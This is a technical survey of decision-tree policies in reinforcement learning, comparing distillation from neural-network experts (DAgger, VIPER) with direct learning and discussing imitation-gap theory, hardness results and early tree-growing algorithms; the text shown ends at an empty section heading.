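# Learning Decision-Tree Policies Directly or Distilling Them from Neural Networks

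## Decision-tree policies and the two ways to obtain them

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act to collect reward. The result is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every situation the agent can meet. Most strong policies are neural networks. Topin, Milani and colleagues (2021) explain in *Iterative Bounding MDPs* that thousands to millions of parameters interact in non-linear ways in these networks, so a human operator cannot readily inspect the policy before it runs in a setting with strict safety or regulatory demands.

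A decision-tree policy is easier to read than a neural network because it chooses each action through a short series of yes/no tests on the current state, which a person can follow one by one. Researchers obtain such trees in two ways. In distillation, they train an expert, usually a neural network, and then fit a tree to its actions. In direct learning, they choose the tree by the reward it earns, with no expert to copy. Researchers disagree about which method gives smaller, better or more trustworthy trees.

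### Markov decision processes and return

Both approaches model the task as a Markov decision process (MDP). Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026), in *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, define an MDP by a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R(s, a), a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state, and a distribution over starting states. At every step the agent observes the state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The new state depends only on the current state and action.

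A policy π maps states to actions. Its return is the total reward it collects, with later rewards counting for less. Since chance may affect the start and the transitions, the quantity to maximize is the expected return:

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, π(sₜ)) ]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and is often set to 0.99. Two related quantities matter for distillation. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy.

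The running example here is a very small MDP that Kohler and colleagues use as their test case. The world is a square of two by two cells. Coordinates x and y run from 0 to 2, so the centre of the lower left cell is (0.5, 0.5). The agent can move up, down, left or right. Actions taken in the lower right cell, the goal, earn a reward, and all others earn nothing. The goal is absorbing, so an agent that reaches it stays there and keeps earning the reward.

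Suppose the reward is 1 and γ is 0.99. An agent that starts in the goal collects 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + ... = 100. An agent one move away can collect 99, and an agent in the upper left cell, two moves away, can collect 98.01. The best action is right in the lower left cell and down in the upper right cell. In the upper left cell, right and down are equally good, as are all four actions in the goal.

### Trees as policies, and how to measure their size

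A decision-tree policy maps a state to an action by following a path from the root to a leaf. Each inner node tests the state, the outcome determines the next node, and each leaf specifies an action. The trees are usually axis-aligned, meaning that each test compares one feature of the state with a threshold. An oblique tree tests a weighted sum of several features, so each test is more powerful but harder to read.

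In the grid world, a tree with one test is optimal if it goes right when x ≤ 1 and down otherwise. From either cell on the left the agent moves right, and from the upper right cell it moves down into the goal. The tree that goes right when y ≤ 1 and down otherwise is also optimal. A tree with no test that always goes right reaches the goal only from the lower row. From the upper row, the agent gets stuck in the upper right corner and earns nothing.

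Three measures of tree size are common in the literature. Depth is the largest number of tests on any path from the root to a leaf, and therefore the most tests a single decision can require. The number of leaves limits how many different cases the policy can distinguish. The number of nodes better reflects the effort of reading the whole policy. A binary tree with k tests has k + 1 leaves and 2k + 1 nodes, and a binary tree of depth D has at most 2ᴰ leaves. A full tree of depth 3 thus has 7 tests, 8 leaves and 15 nodes. Some papers count only the tests as nodes while others include the leaves, so node counts for the same tree can differ by about a factor of two.

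The readability of a decision-tree policy depends on its size. In *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, Vos and Verwer (2023) base their case for trees on simulatability, which is how easily a person can work out by hand what a policy will do. They claim it only for trees under a size limit. A computer can check a tree with thousands of nodes, but a person cannot keep all of it in mind.

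### Why trees are hard to train

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. A small change in a parameter produces a small change in behaviour, and the gradient gives the direction that improves the return. A tree's thresholds have no useful gradient. In the grid world, moving the threshold in "x ≤ 1" to 0.6 or 1.4 has no effect because no cell has its centre between those values, so the gradient there is zero. At 1.5, every cell falls on the "right" side, and the return from the upper row drops from nearly 100 to zero. The choice of which feature to test is also discrete, and the number of possible trees grows very fast with their size.

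The nodes also depend on one another. Vos and Verwer (2024) point out in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* that changing one node can alter many predictions. The effect is worst near the root, where a new split can send states into subtrees fitted to quite different states. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) found in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* that this makes training unstable, and more so in reinforcement learning than elsewhere because the training data change from one round to the next.

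That shift occurs because the decisions are sequential. Ordinary tree learning assumes a fixed table of independent examples with correct answers. The standard algorithm, CART (classification and regression trees), is greedy. It picks the test that best separates the answers at the root, splits the table in two, and repeats this on each half without revising earlier choices. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, notes that such locally best choices often lead to trees that are not the best overall, even with a fixed table. An MDP has no fixed table. Each action influences which states come next, and the right action in one state depends on what the tree does in later ones. For example, if a tree went left in the upper right cell, going right from the upper left cell would no longer be a good choice.

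### Distillation: DAgger and VIPER

Distillation avoids these difficulties because the expert can supply the missing table, giving a correct answer for any state. CART can then fit a tree to that table. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) start from an older idea in neural network compression, that networks outperform simpler models mainly because they are easier to train, not because simpler models cannot represent a good solution. If so, a network can find a good solution and a tree can learn to copy it.

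The obvious way to copy an expert is to record the states it visits and the actions it takes, and to fit a tree to the record. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain why this can go badly. The record covers only states that the expert reaches. Once the student makes a mistake, it may land somewhere unlike anything in the record, make another mistake there, and drift further off. Their remedy is DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which takes the training states from the student's own behaviour:

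1. The expert controls the agent for some episodes, and the algorithm stores each visited state together with the expert's action.
2. A supervised learner fits a first student to the stored pairs.
3. The student takes control. For every state it visits, the expert names the action that it would have taken.
4. The algorithm adds the new pairs to the old ones and fits a new student to the whole collection.
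5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat for a set number of rounds, and the algorithm returns the student that does best in validation.

In a more general version, the expert also makes some of the choices in later rounds, so that poor early students do not fill the collection with states that a better student would never reach. Ross and colleagues report that the simple version often works best. The procedure does not require the expert to be a neural network or the student to be a tree. In their experiments, the experts were a human player of a kart-racing game and a planning program for Super Mario Bros.

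DAgger treats all mistakes alike, and for a tree with few leaves that is a handicap. Some mistakes hardly matter, while others end the episode. VIPER, the algorithm of Bastani and colleagues, keeps DAgger's loop and adds a weight for each state, computed from the expert's value function and Q-values:

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

The weight of a state s is the expert's expected return from s minus its expected return after the worst possible action in s. Before each fit, VIPER draws a new sample from the collected pairs, with probabilities proportional to these weights, and runs CART on the sample. States where a wrong action would greatly reduce the return therefore appear more often in the sample than states where the choice of action makes little difference. If the expert is a network that outputs action probabilities and has no Q-function, VIPER replaces Q(s, a) with the logarithm of the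 probability that the expert assigns to action a in state s.

In the grid world, suppose that a move against a wall leaves the agent where it is. In the upper right cell, V is 99 and the worst move, left, has a Q-value of about 97.03, so the weight is about 1.97. The lower left cell has the same weight. In the upper left cell, the worst move wastes one step, so the weight is 0.98. In the goal, all actions are equally good, so the weight is 0. With exact weights, the expert's arbitrary choices in the goal therefore have no effect on the fitted tree. An expert that learned its Q-values by trial and error has only estimates of them, so in practice the weight there may not be 0.

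A test on the Atari game Pong shows how much smaller this can make a tree. The test used the positions and motions of the ball and paddle as features instead of raw pixels. To reach the perfect score of 21, DAgger needed a tree of 7,967 nodes and VIPER one of 769. For a score of 20, DAgger needed 3,459 nodes and VIPER 127. This is only one game, and 769 nodes are far too many for a person to read, but Bastani and colleagues wanted trees that a program could verify, and a tenfold reduction in size helps with that. Both algorithms have theoretical guarantees, but trees do not fully meet the assumptions behind them.

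### Direct learning

Distillation rewards a tree for agreeing with the expert, and agreement is only a stand-in for return. When a small tree cannot reproduce the expert, the tree that agrees with it most may not be the one that earns most. This is the main argument for direct learning, which optimizes the return itself and has to face the difficulties of training that distillation avoids. The methods fall into several families:

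- Growing methods such as U-Tree, from the 1990s, start with a tiny tree and split a leaf during learning when the experience stored there suggests that two leaves would predict returns better.
- Methods based on soft trees let every test send a state partly down both branches, which makes gradients available, and convert the result into an ordinary tree after training.
- Gradient methods for hard trees keep the tests crisp throughout and bring in gradient information indirectly, for instance by refitting the whole tree in each round to slightly improved action probabilities, as Vos and Verwer do in their algorithm DTPO.
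- Exact methods take a fully known MDP and search the space of trees systematically, either through an integer program or, as in *SPOT* (2025), through policy iteration combined with branch-and-bound search.
- The approach of Topin and colleagues makes the construction of the tree part of the reinforcement learning problem, by giving the agent extra actions that each test one feature against a threshold.
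- Evolutionary methods keep a population of trees, vary them at random and retain those with the higher return.

The distinction between direct learning and distillation is not completely clear. A soft tree learns from reward, but people read a converted version of it, and Marton and colleagues treat the loss from that conversion as the same kind of problem as the loss from distillation.

### A tree in control and a tree that explains a network

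An engineer can use a tree in two ways, which require different evidence. One is to deploy it, so that the tree controls the agent and the expert is no longer needed. Reading the tree then shows exactly what the agent will do in any state, whether the tree was learned directly or distilled, and no matter how closely a distilled tree copies the expert. Predicting what those actions lead to also requires a model of the environment.

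Bastani and colleagues show why exactness is useful. They distilled a 31-node tree for a toy version of Pong, in which the paddle has to keep a ball in play. The tree played perfectly in test runs, but a verification program found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle oscillated and could miss the ball. They added one test at the top of the tree to handle that region, ran the program again, and obtained a proof that the revised tree never loses.

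The other use is to leave the network in control and offer the tree as an explanation of it. This explanation is only approximate. In toy Pong, the tree had a flaw that the original network did not, so anyone who took the tree as a description of the network would have wrongly reported that flaw in the network. A tree could also miss flaws that the network does have, and Bastani and colleagues remark that they cannot know whether the network has other flaws. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin bases her general case against explaining opaque models after the fact on this kind of mismatch.

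The usual measure of the mismatch is fidelity, the share of held-out states in which the tree and the network choose the same action. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) reached 97.9 percent fidelity with trees of about 1,800 tests each, distilled from the networks of five simulated drones. They then built a model from the trees, and a model checker calculated a 0.3 percent probability of collision in it. In the worst case, this result guarantees very little about the networks, because the only general bound they could prove adds the rate of disagreement once for every step of an episode. At 2.1 percent over 200 steps, the bound on the probability is more than 4, which they call vacuous. So they also simulated the networks for 10,000 episodes and found collisions in 0.2 percent. The agreement was looser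 for capturing targets, since the networks captured all of them in 48.2 percent of episodes, against 43.8 percent in the verified model. Farooq and Iqbal state that their method verifies the abstraction and not the networks, so the evidence that the conclusion holds for the networks comes from the simulation.

Fidelity is also a poor guide to how well a tree will do when it is in control. Suppose the expert for the grid world goes down in the upper right cell and right everywhere else, including the goal. The tree "always right" has a fidelity of 75 percent because it disagrees with the expert only in the upper right cell. The optimal tree, right if x ≤ 1 and otherwise down, has the same fidelity because it disagrees only in the goal. Yet the optimal tree performs as well as the expert, while the other never reaches the goal from the upper row. For this reason, *Explainable Reinforcement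 Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) separates the two measures in a balancing task. It reports a fidelity score for its distilled tree, of depth 7 at most, but judges the tree mainly by whether it can keep the system balanced for 1,000 steps in each of 50 consecutive episodes.

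## What theory says about copying an expert with a small tree

A tree that copied an expert perfectly would get the same return as the expert. A tree with a size limit usually has to make some mistakes. Theorists therefore ask how much those mistakes can lower the return, and whether the tree with the fewest mistakes also has the highest return.

### The guarantees, and the term that does not shrink

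Consider episodes of T steps without discounting, in which each step earns between 0 and 1. Suppose a student learns only from states that the expert visits, and disagrees with the expert in a share ε of them. Ross and colleagues recall that such a student can lose up to T²ε of return, because one early mistake can spoil all the steps that follow. DAgger trains on the student's own states instead. For it they prove, here restated in terms of return, that after enough rounds at least one of the students satisfies

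J(student) ≥ J(expert) − u·T·ε_N − O(1)

The last term does not grow with T. The factor u is the largest loss in performance that a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. It is small when the expert can recover within a few steps. When one mistake forfeits the rest of the episode, u can be as large as T, and the bound again grows as T².

The term that matters for small trees is ε_N, the lowest rate of disagreement with the expert that any policy in the student's class can reach on the states collected over N rounds. (The proof uses a loss that is at least as large as this rate.) A tree without a size limit can push ε_N towards zero by adding nodes, which a small tree cannot do. If an expert uses five actions, each in a fifth of the states, a tree with four leaves must be wrong in at least a fifth of them. Over 200 steps with u = 1, the guarantee then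 allows a loss of 40, and further training cannot lower that figure.

Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, call this part of the loss misspecification error and separate it from the errors due to imperfect search and limited data. They study learners that see demonstrations but not the reward. For one algorithm, which chooses from a finite set of policies, they bound the loss by two terms. One falls with the square root of the number of demonstrations. The other is proportional to the distance between the expert's behaviour and the closest behaviour in the set, and more demonstrations do not reduce it. They also argue that a restricted learner should practise in states that its own best policy would visit, since it may be unable to reach the expert's states or to act as the expert would once there.

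Bastani and colleagues base VIPER on an exact identity that measures each mistake by how much return it loses. The total return that the student loses relative to the expert equals the expected sum of V(s) − Q(s, a) over the states the student visits in an episode. Here V and Q are the expert's value functions, and a is the action the student chooses in state s. A tree that minimized this sum on its own states would therefore be the best tree of its size, with no imitation gap.

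VIPER minimizes a cruder loss. It weights each disagreement with the expert by V(s) minus the lowest Q-value in s, as if the student had chosen the worst possible action. In the upper left cell of the grid world, right and down are equally good, yet a tree that goes right where the expert goes down still incurs the full weight. The student's return is guaranteed to be at least J(expert) − T·ε_N, up to a term that grows at most logarithmically. The factor u is gone because the weights inside ε_N now measure how much the worst action would lose in each state. This improves on DAgger's bound if the student is accurate in the states where that loss is large. If the tree is too small to be accurate there, ε_N still cannot fall below some positive value.

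Bastani and colleagues construct an example in which counting mistakes and using the exact loss favor different policies. The agent starts in the middle of a corridor. A reward of T lies down a side passage near the left end, and a slightly smaller reward, T − α with α below 1, lies at the right end. The expert walks left and turns into the passage. The student has only two policies, "always left" and "always right". "Always left" makes a single mistake, at the turn, and earns nothing. "Always right" contradicts the expert at almost every step but earns only α less than the expert. A learner that counts mistakes therefore picks "always left", while one that uses the exact loss picks "always right".

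VIPER's cruder weights would not help here, because they are the same in every cell on the way to either end. An unavailable move ends the episode in this corridor, so the worst action in each of those cells forfeits the whole reward. With equal weights, "always left" again looks like the better copy.

Trees also fall outside the proofs because DAgger's guarantee requires a "no-regret" learner, one whose average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best fixed policy in its class. Learners with a suitably convex loss can achieve this. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that a decision tree's loss is not convex and that no learner with the required guarantee exists for trees, so they use CART as a heuristic. A distilled tree may therefore copy the expert less well than the best possible tree of its size.

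How much the expert's Q-values help a restricted student is also uncertain. A chapter of the thesis *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies a learner that can query the expert's Q-value for any action in any state. If the expert belongs to the student's policy class, a few such queries are enough that the amount of data needed to learn no longer depends on a measure of the class's complexity, but if the expert lies outside the class, the queries do not improve the statistical guarantee. This is a worst-case result about policy classes in general, so Q-values may still help on a particular task.

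The evidence from Pong is also mixed. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that, on the original Atari version, trees with the same number of nodes perform about equally on average with or without VIPER's loss. That contradicts the roughly tenfold reduction in tree size that Bastani and colleagues measured on their own implementation of the game. The 2024 paper lists possible reasons: inaccurate Q-values in the expert, the use of oblique tests, and a limit on leaves instead of depth.

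### An optimal expert that a one-test tree cannot copy

The supplement to the paper by Kohler and colleagues gives a grid-world counterexample small enough to work through by hand. The grid world has eight optimal policies, because two actions are equally good in the upper left cell and four are equally good in the goal. All eight policies earn the same return, so training an expert on reward does not favor any of them.

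The choice of expert matters a great deal for a tree, because a tree with one test can reproduce only two of the eight experts exactly. An expert that goes left in the goal uses three different actions, but a one-test tree has only two leaves. The tree must therefore disagree with that expert somewhere, and the learner has to choose where.

Suppose the expert goes right in the upper left cell and left in the goal. Episodes last 100 steps, start equally often in each cell, and give a reward of 1 for every action taken in the goal, without discounting. A single wrong action then loses at most two steps of reward, so u = 2. The table compares two trees that both go right when x ≤ 1. Each tree's rate of disagreement with the expert is calculated over the states that tree visits.

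| Action when x > 1 | Disagreement with the expert | Loss that u·T·ε allows | Actual loss of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 99% | 198 | 0 |
| Left | 25% | 50 | 49.25 |

The first tree is optimal but disagrees with the expert almost all the time, because the agent spends almost all its time in the goal, where the action makes no difference. The second tree makes an agent that starts in the upper row move back and forth between the two upper cells for the whole episode. The bound is nearly exact for this tree but useless for the optimal one.

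DAgger's extra rounds do not fix the mistake. When the second tree chooses the actions, one episode from each starting cell yields 100 "down" labels from the upper right cell and 199 "left" labels from the goal. Both cells share a leaf, which takes the majority action, and "left" remains the majority in every later round. VIPER with exact Q-values would give no weight to the labels from the goal, so the leaf would switch to "down".

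Kohler and colleagues tested this with experts trained by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates Q-values from experience. They trained for 10,000 steps in each of 100 runs. When several actions had equal estimates, the agent took either the one with the lowest index, a textbook convention, or a random one. Q-learning consistently reached an optimal policy under both rules. They then used DAgger and VIPER to fit one-test trees to the experts at different stages of training.

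The random rule consistently led to a larger share of optimal trees than the index rule, and VIPER found the optimal tree almost every time under the random rule. Under the index rule, the most common expert was the one that goes left in the goal, so imitation found the optimal tree less often. VIPER's poorer results under this rule probably come from errors in the learned Q-values, since an action the agent has tried often in the goal can have a higher estimate than the others.

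The way actions were numbered thus determined how often imitation found a suitable tree when one existed, even though the numbering had no effect on the expert's return. Topin and colleagues make the general point that imitating an expert that a tree approximates poorly leads to a poor tree. In the grid world, the problem is easy to fix because anyone can list the tied actions. In a large task with a neural network as the expert, an engineer would not normally know which of the network's choices are arbitrary.

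### Small optimal trees for mazes

Imitation can miss a good small tree only if one exists. Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, prove that one always exists for a certain family of mazes, if size is measured by depth. Each maze is a grid of integer points in d dimensions, with k axis-parallel boxes as obstacles. Each action changes one coordinate by one, moves are deterministic, and every move carries a penalty of 1 until the agent reaches the goal. Every such maze has an optimal policy that is a tree of depth O(log k + 2ᵈ). In two or three dimensions, the depth therefore grows only logarithmically with the number of obstacles.

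The construction is easiest to follow in the plane:

1. Extend every side of every obstacle into a full line, and draw a vertical and a horizontal line through the goal. The lines divide the plane into rectangles, each of which lies either wholly inside an obstacle or wholly outside. The points where lines cross are the "corners", and their number is at most proportional to k².
2. Treat the corners as the states of a smaller MDP in which the agent moves between neighbouring corners, and compute the shortest distance from each corner to the goal with a standard method such as Dijkstra's algorithm.
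3. Build the top of the tree as a binary search, first over the vertical lines and then over the horizontal ones, to find the rectangle that contains the agent. This takes a number of tests proportional to log k.
4. Below that, compare the corners of the rectangle, of which there are at most four. For each one, add the agent's distance to the corner and the corner's distance to the goal. The leaf sends the agent to the corner with the smallest sum.

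Mansour and colleagues prove that an agent restricted to corners can still follow a shortest path. They take any shortest path and work backwards from the goal. At the last point where the path meets a new line, they reroute it through a corner on that line. This leaves the length unchanged because the order of horizontal and vertical moves inside a free rectangle does not affect the length of a path. They then repeat the argument with that corner as the new goal.

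A maze usually has many optimal policies, some of which need much deeper trees than others. This caused the trouble in the grid world, and the argument here also depends on it. The proof uses an optimal policy that suits a tree, whereas an expert trained on reward learns an arbitrary one.

The theorem is weaker than the paper's title may suggest to someone who wants a tree that fits on a page, because it limits the depth but not the number of nodes. Ten obstacles in the plane can produce 21 vertical and 21 horizontal lines, which form up to 484 rectangles, and the construction gives each free rectangle at least one leaf. A person could follow a single decision in about 13 tests but could not understand the whole policy at once. The tests that compare corners are also oblique, and each leaf holds a short loop, such as "keep moving until this coordinate reaches that value", instead of a single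 action.

The result is also limited in the tasks it covers. The number of corners to compare doubles with each dimension, so a maze with ten dimensions could require more than a thousand comparisons on one path through the tree. The algorithm needs the full map, so the theorem doesn't cover learning from experience. It does cover noise in which every move has the same probability of failing and leaving the agent where it was. This noise multiplies the expected number of steps on every route by the same factor, so the best policy doesn't change. Mansour and colleagues leave open whether the result holds under other noise, whether it extends beyond mazes, and whether shallower trees are possible.

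Shabadi, Fijalkow and Matricon (2024), in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, prove upper limits on the size of optimal policies written as short programs with loops for a class of grid worlds. No such limit can hold for all MDPs. *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (2011) reports that optimal policies for MDPs with a compact description cannot always be written in space polynomial in the size of that description. A decision tree is one way to write down a policy, so for some of these tasks neither distillation nor direct learning can produce a small optimal tree. The best tree under a size limit may still be close to optimal on those tasks.

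### Why the best small tree is hard to find

Even where a good small tree exists, finding it is hard. Constructing an optimal binary decision tree for a fixed table of examples is NP-complete, so unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the size of the input. *1-2-3-Go!* (2024), a paper on tree policies for families of related MDPs, cites this NP-completeness to explain why practical algorithms rely on heuristics.

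*Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage* (Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues, 2021) shows that finding the best tree policy for an MDP is at least as hard as finding the best classification tree. This is because classification is an MDP with a single decision, where the states are the rows of a table, the actions are the possible answers, and the reward is 1 for the correct answer and 0 otherwise. The tree with the highest return is then the tree with the highest accuracy, so any fast method for finding the best tree policy would also find the best classification tree quickly.

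Grand-Clément and colleagues show that in longer tasks, the best tree can depend on where the agent starts, and a policy that also uses earlier states can do better than one that does not. Without the restriction to trees, an ordinary MDP has one policy that is best from every starting state, and standard planning methods depend on this. In the grid world, for example, the best tree with no tests is "always right" from the lower left cell and "always down" from the upper right cell, and each fails from the other's starting cell.

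This hardness arises in distillation when fitting a tree to the expert's labels, and in direct learning when searching for the tree with the highest return. Direct reinforcement learning of trees has the added difficulty of partial observability.

The usual way around the problem is greedy splitting, as in CART, and the standard case where it fails is the exclusive-or function (XOR). An example is a task with one decision and two features, x and y, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Action A is correct when x and y are equal, and action B when they differ. A tree that tests x, then y on each branch, is always right and has three tests and four leaves.

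Among the states with x = 0, A is correct in half and B in half, just as before the split, and the same is true for x = 1 and for both values of y. CART therefore scores a test on x or y alone as worthless, although x and y together determine which of A and B is correct. A learner that stops when no split helps would return a single leaf and be right half the time.

Even if CART keeps splitting, a weakly predictive feature is enough to make it choose a poor first split. If a third feature z indicates the correct action in 60 percent of cases and is otherwise unrelated to x and y, CART tests z first because only that split has an immediate benefit. With a depth limit of two, it can then make only one more test on each side, and neither x nor y alone improves accuracy there. CART's tree is right 60 percent of the time, while the best tree of the same depth is always right. With a depth limit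 of three, CART can reach perfect accuracy, but it needs seven tests instead of three.

The expert does not cause the failure in this example, because a small tree can copy it without error and that copy is also the best policy. VIPER's weights would not help, since every state is equally important. A distilled tree can thus perform poorly because the best copy is a bad policy, as in the grid world, or because CART fails to find the best copy, as with XOR. An exact search for the best copy would fix only the second problem, which can also affect a learner that grows a tree greedily on reward.

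### What the proofs leave open

The corridor and the grid world prove that an imitation gap can exist, but their inventors designed them for that purpose, so they do not show how often a gap occurs in ordinary tasks. The guarantees do not determine the gap's size either, because they only set an upper limit on the loss relative to the expert, and that limit can be 198 when the true loss is zero. The imitation gap is the loss relative to the best tree of the same size, so measuring it requires that tree, which Vos and Verwer set out to compute for 13 MDPs.

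## Early experiments with trees grown during learning

Researchers began growing trees during learning around 1990, before deep reinforcement learning, because an agent with many sensors can receive far more distinct inputs than a table of Q-values can hold. A tree groups many inputs together, so it needs fewer estimates. Researchers rarely aimed to make the trees readable. Roth, Topin and colleagues (2019) note in *Conservative Q-Improvement* that none of the earlier methods they reviewed limited the size of trees or favored smaller ones, except where this improved performance.

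### Splitting a leaf when its values differ

The G algorithm, which Chapman and Kaelbling (1991), in *Input Generalization in Delayed Reinforcement Learning*, compared with neural networks, set the pattern for later work. Finney, Gardiol and Oates (2013), in *The Thing That We Tried Didn't Work Very Well*, explain how it works:

1. The tree starts as a single leaf, so all states share one set of Q-values, one for each action.
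2. The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q-value in its current leaf, and the reward it receives updates that leaf's estimates.
3. Below each leaf, the algorithm keeps a "fringe" of provisional child nodes for every test it could add there, and records rewards separately for each of them.
4. A statistical test checks whether the rewards in the provisional children differ from those in the leaf by more than chance would explain.
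5. If they do, the children become real leaves with their own Q-values and a new fringe.

The tree chooses the best action at each leaf, so it is a decision-tree policy as well as a store of values. In one task, Chapman and Kaelbling found that G reliably reached the optimal policy, while a neural network never did in runs with many parameter settings. They attributed neural networks' success on an earlier task to that task's linearity. The comparison used neural networks from 1991, so it provides little evidence about current ones.

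*Learning Visual Routines with Reinforcement Learning* (McCallum, 1996) applies U-Tree to simulated driving. U-Tree stores raw experience instead of running statistics. Each leaf holds a set of records, with an action, an observation and a reward in each. When a leaf splits, its records move to the new leaves, which therefore start with data. According to Finney and colleagues, U-Tree needs much less experience than G but more computation, because it also uses the records to estimate how states follow one another. It compares provisional children using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which is based on the whole distribution of returns and can detect differences that an average would hide.

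U-Tree can also test earlier observations and actions, such as what the agent did one step ago. Its policies therefore have memory and can handle tasks where the current observation leaves out something important. The fringe can be more than one level deep, which lets the algorithm find features that matter only in combination, as in the XOR problem. However, the number of provisional nodes grows quickly with each level.

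In the driving task, an agent steers a car through slower and faster trucks on a highway, choosing where to look and when to change lanes. It loses 10 points at each step in which it scrapes a slower truck and 1 point at each step in which a faster truck honks behind it, and otherwise gains 0.1. There are more than 2,500 possible sensor readings, and the agent sometimes has to remember three steps. A table covering every sequence of three readings would need about 16 billion entries. U-Tree's tree had only 143 leaves, though that is still too many cases for a person to keep in mind. It also did better than a policy that an expert had written by hand in two hours.

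William Uther and Manuela Veloso extended the method to continuous features in 1998. The original U-Tree branches on listed values such as "near" and "far", whereas Continuous U-Tree has to choose a threshold, as axis-aligned trees do today. Larry Pyeatt and Adele Howe published another variant in 2001, which records the changes to each leaf's Q-values and splits the leaf when those changes appear to come from two different distributions. This suggests that the leaf is averaging over states that need different estimates.

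### Why these trees grow too large

The states in a leaf can differ in value even when the same action is best in all of them. Splitting such a leaf makes the value estimates more accurate but does not change what the agent does. In the grid world, for example, the cells are worth 100, 99, 99 and 98.01. The two cells worth 99 are diagonally opposite, so no leaf of an axis-aligned tree can contain only those two. A tree with exact values therefore needs three tests and four leaves, although one test is enough to act optimally.

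*Policy Tree* (Das Gupta, Talvitie and Bowling, 2015) gives an example in which the difference is larger. An agent with four wall sensors has to go up and then along a corridor to the goal. The discount factor is 0.5, so the value roughly halves with each step away from the goal. An accurate value tree must distinguish all the cells, which requires testing past observations because some cells look alike to the sensors. The optimal policy only needs to test whether there is a wall above, going right if there is and up otherwise. A longer corridor would require a larger value tree but the same policy tree.

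Statistical tests do little to stop this growth. With enough data, a test will detect even a tiny difference, and discounting alone makes the values of states differ with their distance from a goal. Training can therefore keep producing statistically significant splits long after the policy has stopped improving.

*Adaptive Tile Coding for Value Function Approximation* measures how much reward this loses. Its method divides the state space into rectangles and keeps halving them, which amounts to growing an axis-aligned tree. Under a value criterion, it makes the split whose two halves differ most in estimated value, and under a policy criterion, the split that would most often change the chosen action. *Adaptive Resolution Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Reynolds, 2000) also contains the idea of refining a representation at the boundaries between decisions.

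The experiment ran each criterion 25 times on each of two standard tasks. In mountain car, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. In puddle world, a robot has to reach a corner of a field while avoiding two puddles. The policy criterion led to better final policies in both tasks. The value criterion created many small rectangles inside the puddles, where values change steeply but the best action hardly varies. Both criteria used the same rule for when to split, so the advantage came from where they split. However, the agent had a full model of each task, which most reinforcement learners lack.

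Q-values also change while the tree grows, because they depend on the policy the agent is following. Finney and colleagues encountered this problem in experiments first published in 2002. Their agent had to pick up a green block after removing any blocks on top of it. In one version it could see every block, and in others it mainly saw the blocks it was attending to and had to rely on recent history. Their version of G could test past steps and used U-Tree's statistical test. The trees kept growing, so the researchers capped their size to avoid running out of memory. Agents with the restricted view learned faster at first with trees than with a neural network, but stopped improving when their trees reached the cap. The agent with the full view made no progress before its tree reached the cap.

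The researchers describe the cause as an "arms race" between the tree and the policy. Different histories can lead to the same situation, so the tree may give that situation several leaves. The agent can then learn a different action in each leaf, which creates real differences in value that lead to further splits. In effect, the tree needs enough leaves to represent the value function of every policy the agent has followed during training. Part of the problem was specific to this task, where some situations remained ambiguous however much history the agent used. A tree that tests only the current state of an MDP cannot grow duplicate leaves of this kind, but its Q-values still shift as the policy changes.

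Leaf splitting also makes early mistakes permanent. Vos and Verwer point out that Policy Tree and Conservative Q-Improvement, two later methods described below, split greedily and can never revise the tree's structure. The root test comes first, when the agent still acts largely at random and its estimates are poor. A bad root test can roughly double the size of the tree, as in the XOR example. Later policy-gradient methods such as DTPO refit the whole tree instead, and in a two-agent design by Topin and colleagues that descends from U-Tree, an agent learns to choose the tests.

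### Policy Tree

Das Gupta and colleagues choose splits without using value estimates, so they avoid splits that only improve those estimates. Each leaf of a Policy Tree contains a small policy that scores every action with a weighted sum of the state's features and converts the scores into probabilities. These probabilities change smoothly with the weights, so the algorithm can estimate the gradient of the expected return.

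Training alternates between two phases. For 49,000 episodes, the tree stays fixed while gradient ascent improves the weights in the leaves. For the next 1,000 episodes, the weights stay fixed while the algorithm evaluates every possible split of every leaf. It gives the two hypothetical children the same weights as their parent, so the policy is unchanged, and estimates how the return would respond if the children's weights could move separately. It then splits the leaf L on the feature k with the largest gradient:

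(L, k) = argmax ‖∇η(ψ_{L,k})‖

Here η is the expected return and ψ_{L,k} denotes all the weights of the tree after that split. The size of the gradient measures how much a small change in the weights could raise the return. A split therefore gains no special advantage by separating states that differ in value but call for the same action.

The tests used four simple arcade-style games, with ten runs of 500,000 episodes each. Policy Tree did significantly better than a single set of weights without a tree in all four. Random splits brought no improvement, so the gain came from choosing good splits, not just from having more weights. In the game Monsters, the player can kill monsters only while wearing a power suit. In 80 percent of the runs, the algorithm's first split tested for the suit, as a person's probably would.

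These trees gain one split every 50,000 episodes, so they have at most ten tests. They are still hard to simulate by hand, because each leaf contains a weight for every combination of feature and action and draws an action at random. For this reason, Roth and colleagues do not consider the trees directly interpretable. Das Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that noisy gradients can lead to needless splits and leave pruning to future work.

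### Conservative Q-Improvement

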